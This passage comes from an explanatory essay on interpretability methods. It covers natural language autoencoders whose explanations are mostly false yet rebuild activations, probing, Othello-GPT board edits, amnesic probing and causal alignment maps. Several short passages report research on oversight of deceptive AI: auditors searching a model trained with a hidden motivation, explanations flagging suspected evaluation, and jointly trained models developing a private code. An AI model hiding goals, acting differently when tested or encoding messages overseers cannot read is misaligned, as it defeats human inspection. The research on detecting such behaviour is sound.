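The system with the false start ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the normal system, but its claims were still about eleven times less likely to be plausible. Reinforcement learning made its claims slightly more plausible and the normal system's claims much less plausible. Explanations with an FVE of about 0.7 can therefore have very different rates of true claims, even for the same model and layer.

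The penalty on departing from the starting point probably contributed to this result, because in the false-start run it discouraged the verbalizer from moving away from false descriptions. The experiment doesn't show which descriptions training for reconstruction would produce without the penalty, but removing it entirely might make the text unreadable.

### A few true words, or a code?

Zhang and Turner propose two explanations for why an activation can be rebuilt so well from mostly false text. One is that the few true parts provide nearly all the information used to rebuild it. Their NLAs usually write three paragraphs, and the last describes the final word of the input, where the activation comes from. Even the false descriptions generally quoted that word correctly. When they trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of Claude's normal descriptions, it reached an FVE of 0.67, almost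 as high as with the full descriptions.

This shows that the other paragraphs are barely needed, but the last paragraph contains guesses as well as a quotation. The guesses are about what the word belongs to and what will follow, and many of them are false. An NLA trained on the quoted words alone would be a better test.

The other explanation is that false claims work as a code. Claude may consistently invent different kinds of falsehood for different kinds of text, for example one for texts about crafts and another for texts about sport. The reconstructor could then learn which falsehoods go with which activations, as in the example of France and Spain.

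In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims in explanations from Anthropic's released Qwen NLA, each to a false alternative and one at a time. Reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. Paraphrasing the explanations did little harm to reconstruction, but masking their content words made it much worse. The score therefore seems to depend mostly on the general subject and little on any one detail. The 2% is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that is known to be there.

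Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, some false wording became important for reconstruction. Of that wording, 53% to 89% mattered for the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer, but only 8% to 23% mattered for one that had never trained with it. True claims mattered for both. The false wording was mostly a private code between the two models trained together. It arose under ordinary training, without any reward for secrecy, but these were toy systems with fixed templates.

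The same swap would help show how the false-start NLA's explanations allow reconstruction. If the reconstructor from the normal run could rebuild activations from them, the true words and ordinary associations would be enough. If only the reconstructor trained with the false-start NLA could, a code would be more likely. Both may well contribute, since a correct last word could account for much of the variance and systematic falsehoods for some of the rest.

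Denamganaï tested more directly whether true explanations give better reconstructions than false ones. Replacing an explanation with one from another conversation made the reconstruction worse in all 320 comparisons. But when only one claim was changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original explanation gave the better reconstruction just 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%), compared with 50% by chance.

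That comparison assumes that the original claim was true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the released Qwen NLA's claims were unsupported, so many comparisons may have been between two false claims. If a fifth of the original claims were true, and the reconstructor always favored those and favored the original half the time in the other comparisons, it would favor the original 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). The experiment shows that the reconstructor is little help in checking this NLA's claims, but not that it is insensitive to whether a claim is true.

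### How far the replication generalises

Zhang and Turner studied one small and fairly old model with a fifth of the usual data, so their figures may not apply to larger systems. They also used a language model as judge, and its verdicts depend on how it divides the text into claims. A false statement that quotes the right word may get little or no credit. So if 0.7% of the claims are judged plausible, that doesn't mean only 0.7% of the information in the text is true.

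Still, the low rate for the normal system probably wasn't caused by the small dataset or by using Claude as the judge. Lek and colleagues used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to judge the Qwen NLA that Anthropic had trained with more data, and found support for 7.4% of claims, almost the same as Zhang and Turner's 7.6%. For their own retrained version, the rate was 16%.

Larger models seem to produce more truthful explanations. In the same evaluation, the released NLAs for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B had about 24% of their claims supported. Opus 4.6 had higher rates, at least for themes, even though its FVE was only 0.61. The Opus rates come from a different judge and different texts. FVE is also relative to how much a model's own activations vary, so 0.61 for Opus and 0.70 for Qwen aren't quite on the same scale. Still, the comparison gives no reason to expect an NLA with a higher FVE to be more truthful.

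In reruns on three open models, Lek and colleagues found that invention grew, which conflicts with the flat rate for Claude. The difference could come from the models, the training data or the judges. None of these studies found that better reconstruction made a normally trained NLA more truthful.

### Claims about the text and claims about thinking

All these rates are for claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. NLAs are attractive mainly because they might reveal what a model is thinking but doesn't write down, and there is no text to check those claims against. Anthropic acknowledges that NLAs could also invent claims about internal reasoning, which would be harder to detect.

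The error rate for claims about the conversation can't be assumed to hold for claims about the model's thinking. Claims about a model's plan might be more reliable if the activation encodes the plan more clearly than, say, the name of a minor character. They could also be less reliable, because the verbalizer first learned to describe thinking from Claude's guesses. Denamganaï's experiment doesn't rule out either possibility, because it tested only claims that could be checked against the conversation.

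Fraser-Taliente and colleagues indirectly tried to test one such claim, that a model suspects it is being evaluated. Explanations mentioned this suspicion on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. The mentions became more frequent when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of testing and less frequent when they steered it away. They also tended to become less frequent when the prompts were made more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state encoding artificial wording or benchmark formatting would behave in the same way. The results are good evidence that the activations differ between tests and ordinary use, but they don't establish that the difference reflects a belief.

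Sometimes an explanation leads to a prediction that researchers can check against other evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations of its activations referred to Russian long before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training data, with prompts translated into English but responses left in Russian, and they later found such data. This discovery supports the explanations more strongly than their plausibility alone, but one successful case can't show how often such explanations are wrong.

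Researchers can also plant a fact in a model, so that they know the right answer. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a hidden motivation, then had automated auditors look for it without access to the training data. Auditors with an NLA found it in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without one. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it may have supplied some of the answer from knowledge it inherited instead of reading it from the activations. Both are useful to an auditor, but only reading the answer from the activations supports a claim about what a particular activation contains.

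## Does the system use the information that can be decoded from it?

Activations can carry information that the rest of the network ignores. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its hidden layer copies them, so h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and its output is

y = 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂.

A linear probe on the hidden layer recovers x₂ perfectly, and the layer carries 1 bit of information about x₂, the maximum possible. But the output does not depend on x₂. Replacing h₂ with its value for another input never changes the output, whereas replacing h₁ often does.

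Training may not remove the unused copy. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error, and the weight from x₂ to h₂ has no effect as long as the weight from h₂ to the output is zero, so the copy stays unless there is a penalty on large weights. The usual checks on a probe do not show that the copy is unused, because this probe is linear and works just as well on new data.

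### Conditions for representation

In the toy network, h₂ meets only the first of Yetman's four conditions for representation: information, exploitability, robust behaviour and a causal role. Yetman considers the four jointly sufficient but does not claim that each is necessary. Exploitability means that the system's behaviour can depend on the state in a way that fits the state's content. For example, someone who could use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk could not exploit what it shows about the streets.

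A system can use information even if its behaviour is unsuccessful. Someone who always holds a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they are still using the map. Likewise, a network's wrong answers can result from information it uses.

A system may also use information for one purpose and not for another. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes three kinds of information in an AI agent: what an outsider could recover from its internal states, what affects which conclusions it keeps, and what affects whether it judges those conclusions to be justified. A claim that a network uses some information should therefore specify which behaviour the information affects.

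Yetman expects that finding out whether a system can exploit a state will usually require changing the state and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

### Editing the Othello board

Li and colleagues did this with Othello-GPT after decoding the board. The table gives the percentage of squares their probes got wrong at five of the eight layers.

| Probe and network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
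|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, trained | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Nonlinear, untrained | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Linear, trained | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Linear, untrained | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |

The nonlinear probe's error falls steadily up to layer 7 in the trained network, as one would expect if successive layers compute the board, but stays at about 26% in the untrained network. At layer 7, replacing the linear probe with the nonlinear one lowers the error by 20.5 percentage points in the trained network but only 2.5 in the untrained one. The nonlinear probe therefore cannot compute the board from every record of the moves, although it might still be able to compute it from a cleaner record.

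In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a linear probe gets up to 99.6% of squares right if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". Black and white are harder for a linear probe because a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. This is the same-or-different task again, which no weighted sum of the two facts can solve. Their probe of an untrained network got only 34% to 37% right, less than the 61.8% they got by always choosing the most common colour for each square at that point in the game. A well-fitted probe should not do much worse than that guess, so Li and colleagues' untrained baseline is the better one.

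To edit the board, Li and colleagues picked one square in a game and changed it, for example from white to black. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe's output matched the altered board. They repeated the edit at each later layer because a single edit was unlikely to last. Attention brings in activations from earlier moves that still reflect the real board. In one example, the network had restored the original disc by the next layer.

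They scored each edit by comparing the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting every illegal move it predicted and every legal move it missed. Across 1,000 positions that can arise in play, the edited network made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. Across 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it made 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler edit, which added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. The network made 0.10 errors instead of 2.72 when they flipped a disc, and 0.02 instead of 2.73 when they erased one.

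These results are much better evidence of use than the probe's accuracy. The probes were trained only to recover the board, not to predict legal moves. Yet edits guided by them produced almost exactly the legal moves for the altered board, which would be very unlikely unless later layers work out the moves from the same information. The results for unreachable positions also count against the idea that the activations hold only a list of moves from which the probe computes the board, because no list of legal moves leads to those positions.

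The edits show that the board information can control the predictions, but not that the network always relies on it. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer from which they could read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer that gave the correct legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and more often towards the end. Late in the game most empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler rule could be enough to predict them. Yet editing the board information still worked in 1,000 late positions, with 0.112 errors on average. The network probably uses the board information alongside some shortcuts.

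Later work broadly supports the claim that models trained on Othello represent the board internally. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All reached up to 99% accuracy on a test they call unsupervised grounding, and the models learned similar board features. Yuan and Søgaard consider this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier experiments. It shows that the finding holds for more than one network, but accuracy in recovering the board does not test whether the models use it.

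*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the Othello evidence into three levels: predicting legal moves, decoding the board and editing it. An earlier worry was that a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself. The finding that a linear probe can decode the board largely resolves this, since a linear probe can do very little computing. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves. The late-game results suggest that this description is too simple for the second half of the game.

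### Removing the information

Editing shows whether changing the information changes the output. Removal tests ask whether the network can still do its task without the information. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes a property from the activations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. It relies on a procedure called iterative nullspace projection:

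1. Train a linear probe for the property and find its direction w, scaled to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every activation h, leaving h − (h·w)w.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that the first two steps can't show whether the model needs the property, because removing one direction usually leaves the property in place. Many researchers stop there, and treat a large drop in the model's accuracy as evidence that the model needs the property and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Suppose an activation stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read the second copy. If the rest of the network reads the first copy, its accuracy collapses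 even though the information is still there. If it reads the second, its accuracy stays the same even though it depends entirely on y.

Jiang tested this on three tasks in which a network must keep track of something as it reads a sequence. In the parity task, it reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, it combines successive rearrangements of three objects and reports which of the six possible orders results. In the bracket task, it reports how many brackets are open, up to ten. The networks were transformers, two kinds of recurrent network (LSTM and GRU), and two versions of Mamba, which also carries a state forward from one position to the next. All had four layers and 128-dimensional activations, and Jiang trained each on every task from four random starts.

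Jiang removed one direction and then trained a new probe, whose accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 cases. For example, accuracy for Mamba on parity went from 0.987 to 0.988. On the bracket task, the transformer lost nearly a third of its accuracy above guessing, although the new probe still scored 1.000. On parity and permutations, no network lost more than 4.9%, which might suggest that they hardly used the information.

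Jiang got a very different result by repeating the procedure until probes did no better than chance or 100 directions had been removed. In the table, "new probe" is the accuracy of a probe trained after the removal, where guessing gives 0.5 for parity and 0.167 for permutations. "Loss" is the share of its above-chance accuracy that the network lost. Removing the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 0.039.

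| Network | Parity, new probe | Parity, loss | Permutations, new probe | Permutations, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.194 | 0.968 |
| Mamba | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.222 | 0.974 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.184 | 0.981 |
| LSTM | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.561 | 0.925 |
| GRU | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.349 | 0.853 |

Jiang concludes that the networks rely heavily on the information, but Jiang's own check shows that some of the removals were incomplete. After the removal, a new probe could still read parity from the LSTM with 85.9% accuracy, so the LSTM's loss of 0.965 doesn't show what happens when parity is unavailable. The new probe fell to chance before the limit of 100 directions only for Mamba on parity and Mamba-2 on both tasks. The two Mamba-2 results are the best evidence, because in one of the four Mamba runs on parity, removing 23 directions left the new probe at 0.514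 but did not hurt the network's performance. That network may have kept parity in a nonlinear form, which this procedure does not remove.

The bracket task is harder to interpret, because removing 100 of 128 dimensions does a lot of damage whichever ones they are. With 32 directions removed, the transformer lost 0.829, compared with 0.038 when the directions were random. The LSTM and GRU lost 0.281 and 0.140 even when the directions were random.

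Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on parity. Removing 256 of their 768 dimensions reduced their performance by 0.71 and 0.89, compared with less than 0.03 for random directions. Here too the removal was usually incomplete, reaching chance in only 4 of 16 cases across the pretrained experiments.

In the puzzle-solving network from the first section, removing the probes' directions had about the same effect as random controls. Given Jiang's results, new probes must also fail to decode the variables after the removal for this to be evidence that the network does not use them. Jiang's check requires training just one more probe. If a complete removal harms performance, it shows only that the network needs the removed directions, which may also carry other information.

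The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the layer where the network is most sensitive to the probe's direction. On the bracket task, the probe of Mamba-130M was most accurate at layer 23, at 99.0%, but removing its direction there reduced task accuracy by only 0.67 percentage points. Removing a single direction at layer 19 lowered task accuracy by 46.3 points.

### Causal tests with a flexible map

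Some causal tests train their own decoder, so they can go wrong in the same way as a powerful probe. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines tests of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In one task, the network completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm would first work out whether the giver is the first or second person named, then choose the other.

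To test for this algorithm, a researcher takes two sentences with different patterns and replaces the intermediate result for the first with the one for the second, which makes the algorithm choose the other name. Nobody knows where the intermediate result is in a network, so the researcher trains a reversible function, called an alignment map, that turns an activation into new coordinates. To make the swap in the network, the researcher replaces some of the first sentence's coordinates with those from the second, converts the result back into an activation and lets the network continue. The map is trained to make the network's output after a swap match the algorithm's. The score is the share of swaps on held-out sentences for which the two outputs match.

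Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on the map, a perfect match always exists under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to line up with the steps of the algorithm in order.
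5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task matches the network on every swap of this kind. Roughly, this is because each input has its own activation, so the map can identify the input exactly. A swap mixes the coordinates of two inputs, and the mixture usually doesn't correspond to any activation the network produces by itself. The map can therefore convert it into any activation, including one that gives the output the algorithm requires. The map carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to turn the resulting activation into an output.

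The second assumption is reasonable for language models, given the theorem that different prompts almost certainly produce different activations. The third can fail for some networks, although Sutter and colleagues think it usually holds in practice. Their theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it by training on limited data.

In practice, training did find such maps, even for networks that don't meet the fifth assumption. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, models with random weights scored 100% at every size, although they could not do the task. The two smallest models never learned the task and scored lower after full training than with random weights. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a nonlinear map with eight layers gave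 nearly perfect scores throughout training. Linear maps gave nearly perfect scores only once the model was fully trained.

One control did expose the problem: the score was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the maps' training data. The maps had apparently learned something specific to the names in that data, much as a probe can memorise words.

The main reply is that researchers must restrict the map according to a stated assumption about how networks encode information. Sutter and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves. If researchers have reason to think that a network stores a variable along a few directions, the map should be linear, and the result depends on that assumption. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also treats the choice of permitted maps as part of what it means to say that a system carries out an algorithm.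 It gives some support for linear maps, reporting no known case of a nonlinearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use nonlinear codes, so a linear map would miss some real variables.

Sutter and colleagues note that the linear maps followed the Pythia model's own progress more closely than the nonlinear maps did. This makes the linear maps look more trustworthy, but the researchers say they cannot formally justify preferring them. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so they may have learned part of the task too.

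### Linear maps can mislead too

Even a linear map can make idle information look as if the network uses it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine but has no connection to the output. Let h₂ be this neuron, with −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, and let h₁ control whether the next verb is singular (−1) or plural (+1). A linear map could use the coordinates

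a = h₂ and b = h₁ − h₂.

For a sentence about one man, h₁ and h₂ are both −1, so a = −1 and b = 0. Replacing a with +1, its value in a sentence about one woman, and converting back gives h₂ = a = 1 and h₁ = a + b = 1, so the model predicts a plural verb. This happens because the map changes h₁ as well as h₂; changing h₂ alone would have had no effect. The result could be mistaken for evidence that the model makes its verbs agree with gender.

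The same thing happened in real models. In Pythia-1B, a linear map produced a feature through which the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, a linear map produced a more plausible feature, a coordinate that seemed to carry the 1 when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Swapping its value could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Yet removing the two directions the map used left the model's accuracy at 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% after removing random directions.

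By Jiang's argument, this result shows that the model can add without those two directions, but not that it adds without a carry, which it may store elsewhere. *Parasite Features* gives more direct evidence by moving activations to points across the plane found with the map and recording the model's outputs. In both misleading cases, the inputs were separated along one direction, while moving activations along a perpendicular direction changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does follow, the inputs already lay in the part of the plane that produced the matching output.

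The Othello edits are less vulnerable to this problem because the probes were trained only to predict the state of the board. An alignment map is trained on the outputs that the researcher hopes to see after a swap, so it can learn to connect a direction that doesn't affect the output to one that does. A probe's direction could still affect an output by accident, but accidents are very unlikely to produce the right legal moves for 2,000 altered boards, half of which no legal game could reach.
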